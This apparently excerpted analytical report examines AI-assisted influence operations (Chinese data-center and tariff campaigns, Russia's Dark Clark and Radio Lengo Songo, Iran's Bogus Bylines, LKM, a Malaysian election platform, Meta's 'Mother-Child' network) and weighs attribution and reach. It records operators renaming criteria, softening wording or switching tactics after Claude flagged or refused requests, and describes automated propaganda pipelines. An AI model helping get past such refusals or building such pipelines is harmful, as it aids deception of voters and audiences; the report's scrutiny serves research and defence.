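The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", wrote comments and made cartoons about competition between the United States and China. The operators accused the US of using tariffs to dominate technology and of betraying its allies for profit. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) describes a cartoon in which President Trump swings a mallet marked "Tech Dominance" at a wall marked "Global Future". The operators had told the model to show Trump but not China or its leader, Xi Jinping.

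OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) also lists comments in Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan, along with attacks on Israel, antisemitic claims and harassment of dissidents. One user asked the model to design a system that would monitor "key persons" on social media and send warnings. The model gave general advice on storing and managing data but did not suggest ways to collect it.

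OpenAI linked this group to X accounts whose supposed owners complained that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. None of those posts appeared to come from ChatGPT, so the company had no prompts to examine and relied on behavior that outsiders could also have seen. The accounts repeatedly shared posts by the tariff group, and once, accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours.

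OpenAI called the claims about a breach entirely false. It is in the best position to know, but it was also the company under attack, and outsiders cannot inspect its records. OpenAI compared the episode to a 2022 campaign in which Spamouflage accounts attacked Western rare earth companies when Beijing had made that industry a national priority. In October 2025 the Communist Party gave AI a similar status in its recommendations for the next five-year plan. This gives China a plausible motive, but it doesn't show that anyone ordered the posts.

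### What the work reports revealed

OpenAI learned about the operators from the work reports that both groups asked ChatGPT to write or edit, and from other prompts about their jobs. The posts alone would have revealed little about who was behind them.

The data center group's reports covered how to build credible accounts, attract readers and keep platforms from removing the accounts. One dealt entirely with Facebook. Its writers had studied the site's groups, advertising tools, recommendations and complaint system, and they proposed combining ordinary posts with paid ads. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) presents this as a sign of a more sophisticated workflow. However, the data center posts that OpenAI published as examples all came from X, so the Facebook report may describe what the operators hoped to do more than what they had done.

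OpenAI concluded that the operators were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. It did not name the company or say that any client had asked for posts about data centers. For the tariff group, the evidence was mainly the users' vocabulary. They asked for risk assessments of protests, school bullying and crowd movements in Shanghai, in terms used by people connected to China's public security system. One user called the group's accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood platforms with comments. OpenAI could not establish which institution the users belonged to.

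FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, goes further than OpenAI's findings by describing the operators as working "on behalf of Beijing". A contractor with provincial clients has a weaker link to the national government than that phrase suggests, and OpenAI did not establish even a link of that kind for the tariff group.

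Earlier Chinese cases were similar. In OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025), the users wrote sales pitches for social media monitoring tools that ran on other companies' models. OpenAI's *Operation “Sneer Review”* (2025) covers a group that generated posts in bulk and drafted internal performance reviews. One member of the group told the model they worked for China's propaganda department.

Work reports are unusually useful for attribution because operators use them to explain to a manager or client who is behind the covert posts and what they are for, which the posts are meant to hide. But OpenAI published only descriptions of the reports, so outside researchers cannot judge how well the reports support its conclusions.

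### How many people saw the data center posts

OpenAI found little or no engagement with most of the posts it identified. It gave a Category One rating, the lowest on the Breakout Scale, in its chapter on the tariff group. CyberScoop reported that the two campaigns were rated one and two. The higher rating would fit the data center group, since OpenAI wrote that this group had posted on multiple platforms, which is enough for Category Two even without an audience.

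At the end of August, X announced that it had found about 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese bot farm, including 200 (0.1%) that posted about AI and energy, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). X did not publish figures on how many people had seen the posts or explain what the other accounts were doing.

Darren Linvill, who studies online influence campaigns at Clemson University, searched for the posts in a Clemson archive that keeps data from suspended accounts. He used an obscure hashtag, "capacityauction", from X's screenshots. The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that he found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. X had suspended each account after two or three posts. At that rate, 59 accounts would have produced more than 90 posts, so his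 search probably missed posts without the hashtag.

Linvill said that no real people had seen the posts about data centers. He also found that X's case was clearly connected to the one OpenAI had published in June, and some posts appeared in both disclosures. X's announcement also used OpenAI's phrase about trying to "manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI". The two announcements are therefore poor evidence of two separate campaigns.

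In the Facebook report, the operators had written about keeping accounts running for the long term, but the accounts Linvill found on X had barely started posting when X suspended them.

### OpenAI's interest in the subject

Others in the technology industry were already blaming China for opposition to data centers when OpenAI published its report on June 10. Five days earlier, Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) had reported these claims and critics' reply that the industry was using China as a bogeyman. The chairman of the House energy committee had also asked for a government briefing on possible Chinese influence.

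Some of the accusations were far more specific than the evidence. The investor Kevin O'Leary, who was developing a huge data center in Utah, claimed that two local organizations were working for the Chinese government and spoke of millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), an NPR story, reports that both organizations denied working for the Chinese government. NPR checked the tax documents of one, Alliance for a Better Utah, and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade.

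OpenAI did not endorse this theory. It called the debate legitimate and said the public's concerns predated the operation. Nimmo, its principal investigator, told reporters, "This was not a case of an influence operation creating a debate." According to CyberScoop, he also said that many people on both sides held reasonable and sincere views. He objected to foreign operators posing as Americans to shape the discussion.

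CyberScoop nonetheless noted that OpenAI, which has sought funding to build data centers, was not a neutral party. The company's interest is easier to see in its framing than in its factual findings. It called AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership" and gave prominent treatment to a campaign that it said almost nobody noticed. It also wrote that the operators were "claiming" that data centers raised electricity costs, but did not discuss whether this was true. TechSpot objected that prices were rising, citing Bloomberg's finding of increases of up to 267% in areas near data centers. The operators had not made up the issue, although 267% is the top of the range and does not show how much of the rise data centers caused.

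Independent researchers had similar reservations. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, said that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centers came from a big technology company with a "vested interest" in building them, according to The Next Web. X's owner, Elon Musk, also has companies that rely on data centers. In June, Linvill said, "We haven't found much," according to Michigan Public. He could not rule out secret payments to influencers, but he thought the people speaking against data centers were real and held their own opinions. In his experience, China cares more about what Americans think of China than about what they think of a local building project.

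Polls support the view that the opposition is real. In a University of Pennsylvania survey from early August, 61% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area, up 12 points from February and March. A few dozen accounts that posted for a few days in January, with no visible engagement, could not plausibly have caused that change. When Texas governor Greg Abbott moved to restrict data centers that month, he said he was responding to constituents and that China had nothing to do with it.

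Linvill's search supports OpenAI's account of the posts and their tiny audience, though the link to a government contractor still depends on chat records that only OpenAI holds. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta accepted that failed operations are worth removing but worried that politicians, some of whom were already inflating X's 200 accounts to 200,000, would use this operation to dismiss real opposition.

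Renée DiResta, who used to analyze such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, described how outsiders once checked a platform's claims. In October 2022, Twitter gave researchers the posts from six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the US midterm elections. The researchers counted 705,864 tweets, about 84% of which had received no likes. In August 2026, by contrast, Linvill had to start from a hashtag in a screenshot.

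## Russian and Iranian operations that reached news outlets and broadcasters

In October 2026, OpenAI exposed two operations that drew many more readers than the Chinese posts about data centers, which had almost none. The Russian operation used a fake research center as a front, and the Iranian one used invented journalists. A month earlier, Anthropic had described Russians who used its Claude models to write for a radio station in the Central African Republic and for the Russian state media outlets Sputnik and RT.

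These cases are a good test of a claim OpenAI has made since its first report on influence operations, in May 2024, which said that its services had not significantly increased the operations' audiences. Michigan Public (2024) reported Nimmo's explanation that AI helps operators write more and translate better but does not solve their main problem, which is distribution. If Nimmo was right, the operations that did find audiences should have had something besides a model, such as a station they controlled or editors who accepted their articles.

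### Dark Clark's school hoaxes and fake recordings

OpenAI named the Russian operation "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, the persona who supposedly ran its research center. The operators prompted ChatGPT mainly in Russian and used VPNs to reach it, as the Chinese data center group did. They targeted several Latin American countries, including Peru, Ecuador, Bolivia and Argentina. They spent much of their effort trying to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and some on those countries' domestic politics.

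The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reported that they had the model produce forged "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which later circulated online.

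In their most elaborate hoax, which needed very little text, schools in Lima received instructions on May 21 that seemed to come from the regional education authority. BlackSeaNews's *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту* (2026) reports that the schools were to spend 10 to 15 minutes honoring three Ukrainian political figures on a nonexistent "National Day of Cultural and Linguistic Diversity". The instructions mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose memory still causes friction between Ukrainians and Poles.

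The operators told their superiors that some schools had complied and sent back photographs. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some of which included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. The hoax came to light only two months later, after the Ukrainian embassy made inquiries and Peru's education ministry issued a warning.

In a similar deception in Ecuador, schools received forged instructions to hold a ceremony swearing loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and to Erik Prince, the former head of the American private military company Blackwater. Some schools complied, which caused a scandal in the regional media, and the education minister condemned the ceremonies.

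*OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) lists several other fakes, spread as video or audio, that drew a public response. In March, the fact-checking outlet Lupa Media examined a TikTok video that falsely accused Ecuador's government of using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. The operators also spread fake recordings of Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. During antigovernment protests in Bolivia in May, they released a recording of a supposed employee of the state water company, who claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim.

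### The Social Research Center

The operation's front, the Social Research Center, described itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. Under the name Mia Clark, the operators hired researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work. In reports they prepared with ChatGPT, they also discussed pay scales and hiring and firing decisions. According to Johnson, OpenAI concluded from these details that the operators probably controlled the center rather than just working for it or watching it. OpenAI called the operation the most complex attempt to run a front identity that it had disrupted.

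The researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, reports that OpenAI found more than 60 articles published through the center. Most of the center's output seems to have been the researchers' original work, whereas OpenAI had found mostly copied articles at the Burke Institute.

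It is less clear what the Russians gained from the center. Johnson describes it as a way to seed propaganda in the news, but honest research on Indian migrants would do little to harm Ukraine. The center may have been meant for later use, since real staff and publications give an organization a respectable name. The staff could also have supplied local knowledge without realizing what it was for. The hoaxes that drew attention relied on forged emails, recordings and a video, so the center's articles do little to explain the operation's reach.

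### The evidence for Category Five

OpenAI rated Dark Clark as Category Five on Nimmo's Breakout Scale, the first time it had given that rating to an operation it disrupted. The category covers only content that celebrities or politicians repeat. The Polish politician's reaction probably fits this best, at least if the politician believed that the schools had honored Bandera of their own accord. The Ecuadorian minister criticized the ceremonies and the Bolivian government denied the recording's claim, but critical attention also counts.

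The operation could arguably even be placed in Category Six, which covers concrete actions as well as policy responses, if children in Peru and Ecuador took part in ceremonies because of forged instructions. However, the scale measures spread, and a forged instruction, like a threat to a dissident, can affect what people do even if it reaches no one else.

The operators' claims are unreliable. They took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and BlackSeaNews reports that they asked ChatGPT to find real incidents they could present as their work. In their reports, they also took credit for a fabricated story about the sale of a Brazilian influencer to Ukraine and for rumors of limits on cash withdrawals in Bolivia. As with the Chinese status reports, a matching news story is weak evidence that the operators caused the event.

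The forged documents and audio scripts are better evidence. If ChatGPT wrote a script and a recording of the same words appeared afterward, the operators could not have taken the idea from the news. The Lima hoax may be similar. It became public in July, so a report written before then would have contained information that few outsiders had. Public fact-checks and official denials confirm that the fakes were noticed, but they don't establish who made them.

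OpenAI did not attribute Dark Clark to a Russian agency or company, but it saw one possible connection to Politology, also known as La Compania. This network grew out of the operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenary group until his death in 2023. The operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more than about any other Russian organization. They also claimed credit for activities that others had already linked to the network, including anti-government graffiti in Buenos Aires and a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs.

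OpenAI couldn't determine whether they claimed those activities because they worked for Politology or were taking credit for its work, as they did with other events. BlackSeaNews nonetheless states as fact that Politology ran the operation, which is more than the evidence supports.

Lautman summarizes a February 2026 investigation by Forbidden Stories and its partners, based on leaked documents, which found that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) had taken over the Politology network. The investigators identified more than 60 Russian operatives, who recruited journalists and paid local outlets in Africa and Latin America to publish stories. If Dark Clark was part of this network, some of its press coverage may have been bought, but OpenAI's finding that stories appeared in the press does not show how they got there.

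### Bogus Bylines

The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", had a simpler method. Its operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to online publications. They wrote to ChatGPT mostly in Persian and used it to improve long English articles, draft emails to editors and write internal reports.

OpenAI found almost 100 articles that about a dozen outlets had published or syndicated under these names. Because the total includes syndicated copies, it may count some articles more than once. The articles ran from July 2025 to October 2026, the month of OpenAI's report. They averaged six or seven a month, a plausible pace for a small group of freelancers.

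The outlets were small or medium-sized and mostly covered international affairs. OpenAI did not name them, but Bot Mutiny reports that NPR identified two, the UK-based Middle East Monitor and the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site. Middle East Monitor did not respond to NPR. Daily Kos said the section is separate from its staff's reporting, and a disclaimer on the site says staff do not review community posts before publication. An article there therefore shows that the operators could open an account, but not that they could convince an editor.

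One of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, but only a fraction of them would have seen any particular article. Johnson notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions on social media. OpenAI's Category Four rating therefore reflects where the articles appeared more than how many people read them.

The same operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian on a range of political topics. OpenAI found few likes, views or replies and rated the commenting as Category Two. The articles and comments are the closest thing in these reports to a controlled comparison, because the same people used the same model but only the articles appeared under the names of established publications. The comparison is imperfect because the articles were longer and the operators put more work into each one. Success was also judged by publication for the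 articles and by engagement for the comments, and the gap would look smaller if both were judged by engagement alone.

ChatGPT may have helped the articles get published. Linvill, the Clemson researcher, told NPR that AI had given the operators language that "looked and felt and read authentic" enough for legitimate outlets to publish it. An editor might reject a clumsy article by an unknown writer but accept the same argument in fluent English, and a well-written email makes the writer seem more professional. But operators could get the same help from a human translator, and the outlets may have wanted articles with this point of view. A count of rejected pitches, ideally from before and after the operators began using ChatGPT, would show how much the model contributed.

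OpenAI said the activity looked like the work of a commercial actor paid to run a campaign, but it could not identify the firm or a client.

### Radio Lengo Songo

The Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines operators had to get their material into other people's outlets, but a Russian-speaking person in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, had access to a radio station. Anthropic removed an account this person used to produce daily content for Radio Lengo Songo, which broadcasts on 98.9 FM. According to research that Anthropic cites, the Wagner Group created the station in 2017 and funded it. Anthropic found the account through a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, whose *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) had already tied invoices for both chatbots to a key Politology figure in the country.

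The user gave Claude a topic and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, briefings, graphics and posts. Most of the material Anthropic sampled supported the government and Wagner or attacked France and the opposition. It read as if a Central African journalist had written it. The user also told Claude to avoid the formatting habits that make AI text recognizable.

Pro-Russian Telegram channels and local news outlets carried the station's material. The operators also got content onto the national broadcaster by offering places on SputnikPro, a Russian training program for foreign journalists, in exchange for airtime. The broadcaster's listeners would have had little reason to suspect that the material came from Russia.

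More unusually, Claude helped manage the staff. The user had it write job descriptions and employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". Claude also produced criteria for scoring journalists' articles and a three-strike dismissal process. The operators then scored the staff's work and asked Claude which employees to keep or fire. When Claude pointed out that the criteria rewarded political views, the user gave the criteria neutral names and kept scoring.

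So the operators used Claude both to write some of the propaganda and to help control the people who distributed it. A journalist who might lose a job over a low score has a strong reason to follow the political line, even in articles they write themselves. Anthropic did not say how many journalists the operators scored or whether they fired anyone on Claude's advice.

Claude refused the most dangerous request, which was to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The user then switched to stories based on anonymous sources. The change may have protected the people the user wanted to name, though Anthropic did not report whether the anonymous stories went on air. The user also used the account to forge documents from the gendarmerie and the defense ministry, and to keep information on opposition politicians up to date.

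Anthropic concluded that the user was the local media coordinator for Politology, which it believes the SVR has controlled since late 2023. This attribution is much firmer than OpenAI's for Dark Clark, and the outside researchers had independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. After Anthropic's report, an opposition platform in the Central African Republic called for an investigation, according to Executive Digest's *Oposição centro-africana pede investigação sobre operação russa com uso de IA* (2026).

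Anthropic rated the operation Category Four. It cited the daily broadcasts, the Telegram channels and the local outlets, but gave no estimate of how many people listened. The rating is a slightly awkward fit because a station that Wagner set up was already part of the operation. The local outlets and the national broadcaster are better evidence that the content spread. The station's audience can't be attributed to Claude, because the station was on the air years before chatbots could write its scripts.

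### Claude at the Sputnik and RT news desks

Anthropic also removed four accounts whose users worked on material for Russian state media. Their output went to Sputnik's services for Moldova, Latin America and Africa, to the news agency RIA Novosti and to RT's English-language newsroom. All of these outlets already had professional editors, and the users gave Claude work that a junior editor would otherwise do.

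One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. The user also spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 28, 2025. Anthropic's report covers activity the company disrupted from December 2025 onward, so the ban came too late to affect that vote.

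Another user, a contractor, had Claude rewrite material from Telegram channels in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik. The contractor also supplied "A Toda Potencia", a Telegram channel that posed as an independent local voice while a Sputnik presenter and producer oversaw it. An employee of a state-owned outlet used Claude for on-screen text, headlines and voiceover scripts. The source material came from Russian newswires, the defense ministry and the SVR.

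RT and Sputnik are openly Russian state outlets, so not all of this activity fits the usual definition of an influence operation. But the Spanish-language channel hid its connection to Sputnik, and several outlets repeated the same Russian story so that it seemed independently confirmed. In a Russian state media case, an actor also told Claude to remove its warnings that some claims were unverified and to present everything as confirmed. Readers of the finished story would not know about those warnings.

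Anthropic looked for the published versions and found a few. A post on the Telegram channel "Sputnik Moldova 2.0" matched Claude's text exactly and had about 2,000 views. Similar headlines appeared on RIA Novosti, and other pro-Kremlin sites republished its article. A Sputnik Africa post on X also matched Claude's text exactly. Anthropic confirmed that at least some of the broadcast material had aired in Russia.

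Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' total output passed through Claude. It gave these accounts no Breakout Scale rating, and any rating would have been hard to interpret. A caption on a television news program may reach a very large audience, but viewers would have seen some caption even if Claude had not written one. Claude plausibly increased the amount of work that one employee could do. Anthropic believes the increase was large but did not publish before-and-after figures.

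### How much distribution explains

The table compares how each operation reached an audience with what AI did for it.

| Operation | Route to an audience | Main uses of AI | Evidence of reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark | Forged instructions, fake recordings and press coverage | Reports to superiors; some forged documents and audio scripts | Fact-checks, official denials and reactions from politicians | Five |
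| Bogus Bylines: articles | Online publications | Improving articles and drafting pitches | Almost 100 articles at about a dozen outlets | Four |
| Bogus Bylines: comments | Social media | Writing comments in batches | Few likes, views or replies | Two |
| Radio Lengo Songo | FM radio, Telegram and local outlets | Scripts, posts, contracts and staff scoring | Daily broadcasts, with no listener figures | Four |
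| Sputnik and RT desks | Established state media channels | Articles, headlines, captions and scripts | About 2,000 views for one post; at least one broadcast | None |

The volume of text does not explain the ratings. Anthropic's report also covers a French advertising agency that used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles on its own network of false news sites. That is about 90 times as many as Bogus Bylines placed, but Anthropic put the network in Category Two. OpenAI saw Dark Clark's operators use ChatGPT mainly for paperwork, yet that operation has the highest rating.

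OpenAI says that, of the 30 influence operations it has exposed, those that got content into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. Anthropic similarly found that operations had the widest genuine reach when state media distributed their content by radio, satellite or television.

This pattern partly results from how the companies measure reach. On the Breakout Scale, an operation that gets into the news rates above one that stays on social media, even if fewer people read the article than would have seen a popular post. The Sputnik Moldova post, for example, got only about 2,000 views despite having an established channel behind it. The officials' responses to Dark Clark are stronger evidence of reach, since governments don't usually deny a rumor that nobody has heard.

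The selection of cases matters here too, because OpenAI's 30 would not include an operation that used AI to build a large social media following unnoticed.

Even so, the evidence supports a version of Nimmo's claim. In each case that reached beyond social media, the operators used a channel that people already trusted or had to take seriously, such as a broadcaster, a publication or an education authority, and chatbots did not create any of these channels. Hired locals were important at Radio Lengo Songo, where they worked for the station, but there is little sign that the researchers at Dark Clark's center helped its hoaxes spread.

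Operators also used AI in distribution. They used ChatGPT to help persuade editors to run articles and Claude to help keep a station's journalists in line. OpenAI wrote that the two operations it reported "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. That could let the same number of people run more front organizations or pitch to more editors, which ratings of single operations would not show.

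## Firms that sell influence: cases from France, Turkey, Israel and Kenya

Private firms sold influence operations long before chatbots could write the posts, and AI developers' reports on these operations have included such firms from the start. In May 2024, OpenAI and Meta both exposed STOIC, an Israeli political marketing firm whose fake accounts posted AI-written comments, many about the war in Gaza. In June 2025, OpenAI linked ChatGPT accounts to a marketing company in the Philippines that had produced short comments praising President Ferdinand Marcos. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a commercial service had used Claude to run more than 100 personas on Facebook and X. Software Plaza's *Claude AI Exploited in Global Influence Campaign Using 100+ Fake Political Personas* reports that the service had clients from Iran, Kenya, the United Arab Emirates and several European countries, and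 that its accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users.

Meta and Anthropic described four more cases in August and September 2026. Three appear to be influence-for-hire, meaning that a private firm sells the operation to clients, and the fourth probably is too. Neither Meta nor Anthropic established who was paying in any of the four cases.

### LKM Company's news sites

Anthropic removed a Claude account that it traced to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The account produced articles for about 70 websites that posed as independent local newsrooms. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake X accounts commented on and spread the articles. Anthropic counted at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, for audiences on six continents.

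The operators registered the sites' domains from France within a ten-week period in mid-2025 and created most of the commenting accounts that June and July. They gave many of these accounts AI-generated profile photos and published the articles under the names of invented journalists.

Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch, but the operators also used software to turn real journalism into propaganda. The software gave Claude a news story and asked for a version with a particular political slant, tailored to readers in a particular country. Claude had to return the text in a fixed structure, formatted for the web, within an exact character limit and with three or four links to other pages on the same site. The software could then publish the article automatically. Anthropic found that the operators had designed the articles to raise the sites' search rankings, which was the purpose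 of the links.

The operators repeatedly had the same story rewritten with opposite ideological slants for different audiences. Anthropic did not publish a matching pair of articles, so this example is invented. Suppose a newspaper reports that a city is raising its bus fares. The version for a conservative site could blame wasteful spending by the left, while the version for a progressive site could blame budget cuts by the right. Both could give the correct fare, so a reader who checked it would find nothing wrong.

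The operators also added political angles to stories that had none, and moved stories to unrelated regions without their original context. They could, for instance, present a local crime as evidence of a trend in another country.

On September 11, 2025, the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, adjusting the tone for each region. Real newspapers that run the same news agency story within minutes of each other usually credit the agency, but each of these sites presented itself as a separate newsroom with its own reporters.

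### What LKM may have been selling

The Congolese articles are the best clue to a client. They usually supported the DRC government's position, especially on mineral deals and tensions with Rwanda. In the network's first weeks, most of the fake personas following its X accounts had ties to the DRC, and its Congolese news page became the most shared account in the operation. Anthropic thought one or more customers with a stake in the conflict might be behind this, but it could not confirm who they were and found no evidence that any government was directing the work.

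Anthropic called this a heavy focus on the DRC, but it found only 318 such articles, less than 4% of the total. Some of the other articles may have been for other clients, since the network also concentrated on the United States, Brazil and France. Others may have been filler that made the sites look like real newspapers.

Anthropic wrote that the network changed its politics according to who was paying. The contradictory articles make this plausible, but Anthropic did not identify any payments. An advertising agency might also publish slanted stories for both sides to attract visitors, or to build up sites whose search rankings it could later sell. Neither motive would explain why so many of the early fake followers had ties to one country, so the Congolese work seems more likely to have been commissioned than the rest.

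Anthropic said it linked the sites to each other and to a single Claude account through their shared hosting setup. It did not say how it linked that account to LKM, which does not appear to have replied publicly.

Anthropic said it had disrupted the operation early, before it could build a real audience, but the disruptions in its report began in December 2025, almost three months after the simultaneous articles about the DRC. The operators had automated the writing and publishing, but most of the content Anthropic identified still drew little visible engagement, and the company rated the operation Category Two.

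### A platform for Malaysian elections

Anthropic removed an account that had used Claude to build and run a platform for manipulating elections, aimed mainly at Malaysia. It reported "clear links" to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that it said sold access to the platform. The operator presented the platform as a tool for fighting disinformation, but advertised it in its own documentation as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

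The operators loaded census results, electoral data and millions of voter records into the system. They used these to profile voters in each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies and to target divisions over race, religion and royalty, which are especially sensitive subjects there. The platform also managed about 1,000 fake X accounts, which it made look like ordinary users before using them. Users could set how many artificial views each target should receive and track the results on dashboards built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

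The operators also ran a false news site, "Malaysia Pulse", and registered its domain on May 10, 2026. Like LKM, they had Claude rewrite real reporting and published it under invented bylines. They republished articles from Russian and Chinese outlets, including Sputnik and Xinhua, and removed the references to their state sources, so readers would have taken the articles for independent Malaysian journalism. Anthropic did not report that either government was involved, and the operators may just have wanted free articles.

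The platform's most directly harmful output was a set of fake intelligence dossiers with allegations against an opposition politician and civil society organizations. When Claude researched the allegations, it found nothing to support them. It identified one dossier as material for political defamation and refused some requests, at least in part. The operators then negotiated milder wording and kept working toward the same result. The refusals may have slowed them down, but according to Anthropic they still had a working set of dossiers, accounts and dashboards.

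Some of the most striking numbers in this case come from the seller's own software or describe what someone wanted it to do.

| Figure | Source | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 222 constituencies | Electoral data the operators loaded into the platform | They could profile voters in every seat, but not that they reached them |
| About 1,000 fake X accounts | Anthropic's description of the network | The size of the network, but not its audience |
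| Likes and views in the millions for a senior official's account | The seller's dashboard | What the software recorded, which Anthropic could not verify |
| One million artificial views for the prime minister's account | A request Anthropic saw | What someone asked for, but not what the platform delivered |

A company that sells views has an obvious reason to show its customers large numbers. Even if the numbers were accurate, they would be little evidence of what Malaysian voters saw or thought. Each of the 1,000 accounts would have had to supply about 1,000 views to reach a million. Software might manage that, but none of the views would have come from a real person.

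Anthropic found no sign that the operation had spread into genuine communities and rated it Category Two. The operation's YouTube channel had posted only one video.

### Denials and a stalled inquiry

Anthropic published its findings on September 10, and companies and officials in both countries soon responded. In a LinkedIn statement the next day, BBS Bilisim denied any "involvement, knowledge, or approval," according to Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI to sway M'sian* (2026). The company said it was checking whether someone, possibly a former associate, had used its name or digital assets without its knowledge, and that it planned to file a criminal complaint once it had initial findings.

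This explanation is hard to assess because Anthropic did not publish details of the "clear links". If they were documents bearing the company's name or the use of its servers, a former employee could have been responsible. Payments from the company's bank account would be harder to attribute to a former employee. BBS Bilisim's statement also left open the possibility that the platform was real but built by someone else.

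The technology site DonanımHaber's *Anthropic’ten Türk şirketine seçim manipülasyonu suçlaması* reports a second denial, in which the accused company blamed a similarity of names. 12punto's *Anthropic’ten Türkiye bağlantılı seçim manipülasyonu iddiası* (2026) gives the name of the company that issued a denial as "BBS Teknoloji". This may be a different business that readers had confused with BBS Bilisim. If it is the same one, it has offered two different explanations, since a company that only had a similar name would have no need to look for misuse of its own servers.

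The client's identity is just as unclear. Bianet's *Turkey-based company linked to Malaysian election influence operation using Claude* (2026) described the operation as supporting Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim. The request for a million views and the dossier on an opposition politician both fit that description, but they indicate whom the operators wanted to help, not necessarily who hired them. 12punto reported that Anthropic did not know who had financed the operation and had found no evidence that Anwar, his party or the government ordered it.

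Anthropic found that the operators had sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, but it had no evidence that they got one. The MCMC denied taking part in any effort to influence political sentiment, according to Utusan Malaysia's *MCMC nafi manipulasi sentimen politik* (2026). *Laporan Anthropic* (Haizan, 2026) quotes the MCMC's statement that such activities were outside its functions and mandate. The denial is compatible with Anthropic's account, because a firm can seek a contract that the other side never considers.

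By mid-November, the Malaysian government had asked Anthropic for information about the operation, according to Tjekdet's *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026). On November 23, more than ten weeks after Anthropic's report came out, Morden's *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response* (2026) reported that the regulator was still waiting for a reply.

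The MCMC needs evidence from a foreign company to investigate a platform whose sellers apparently hoped the MCMC would be a customer. Malaysians who doubt the MCMC's denial also have little evidence to check it against, because Anthropic or the seller holds the records that might identify the platform's customers.

### The "Mother-Child" network

Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, four Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts that it linked to people in Israel. It concluded that these people were running an influence-for-hire business, probably for several clients. Unlike Anthropic, Meta did not name a company.

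The network's main accounts posed as local news sources, civic groups, religious organizations and political activists. They posted partisan content in Togo and Gabon, attacked the governments of Iran and Angola, and ran campaigns against immigrants and Muslims in France, Britain and Australia. The operators also directed a small group of automated accounts at New York City's mayoral campaign.

The operators called their method "Mother-Child". The main accounts were presumably the mothers. When a main account posted, clusters of simpler fake accounts replied with comments that software had generated through an AI company's service. The operators wanted the post to look popular so that the platform would show it to more people.

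Fake accounts have long left comments to make posts look popular, but a language model can tailor the comments to each post. A simple bot might leave a generic comment such as "Great post!" even under an article about a stabbing. With a model, an operator can generate dozens of differently worded reactions to what the article says. This makes the comments more convincing and removes the repetition that might expose the accounts. Even if the comments persuade no one themselves, they can help by bringing the main post to people who would not otherwise have seen it.

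About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the network's Instagram accounts, more than three times the number for any other influence network in Meta's report. Another 32,500 followed its Facebook Pages. The operators spent only about $100 on ads, so they did not build this following by advertising on Meta's services. The Burke Institute's operators spent far more but attracted only a few hundred followers.

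Even if all 1,044 of the network's fake Instagram accounts followed the main ones, they would make up only about 0.4% of the 248,000 followers. Other followers may also have been fake, since anyone can buy followers from another seller. Meta did not say how many followers were genuine or whether the automated comments had increased the posts' reach. The main accounts might have attracted followers without the comments, because angry posts about immigration already have a large audience in several of the countries.

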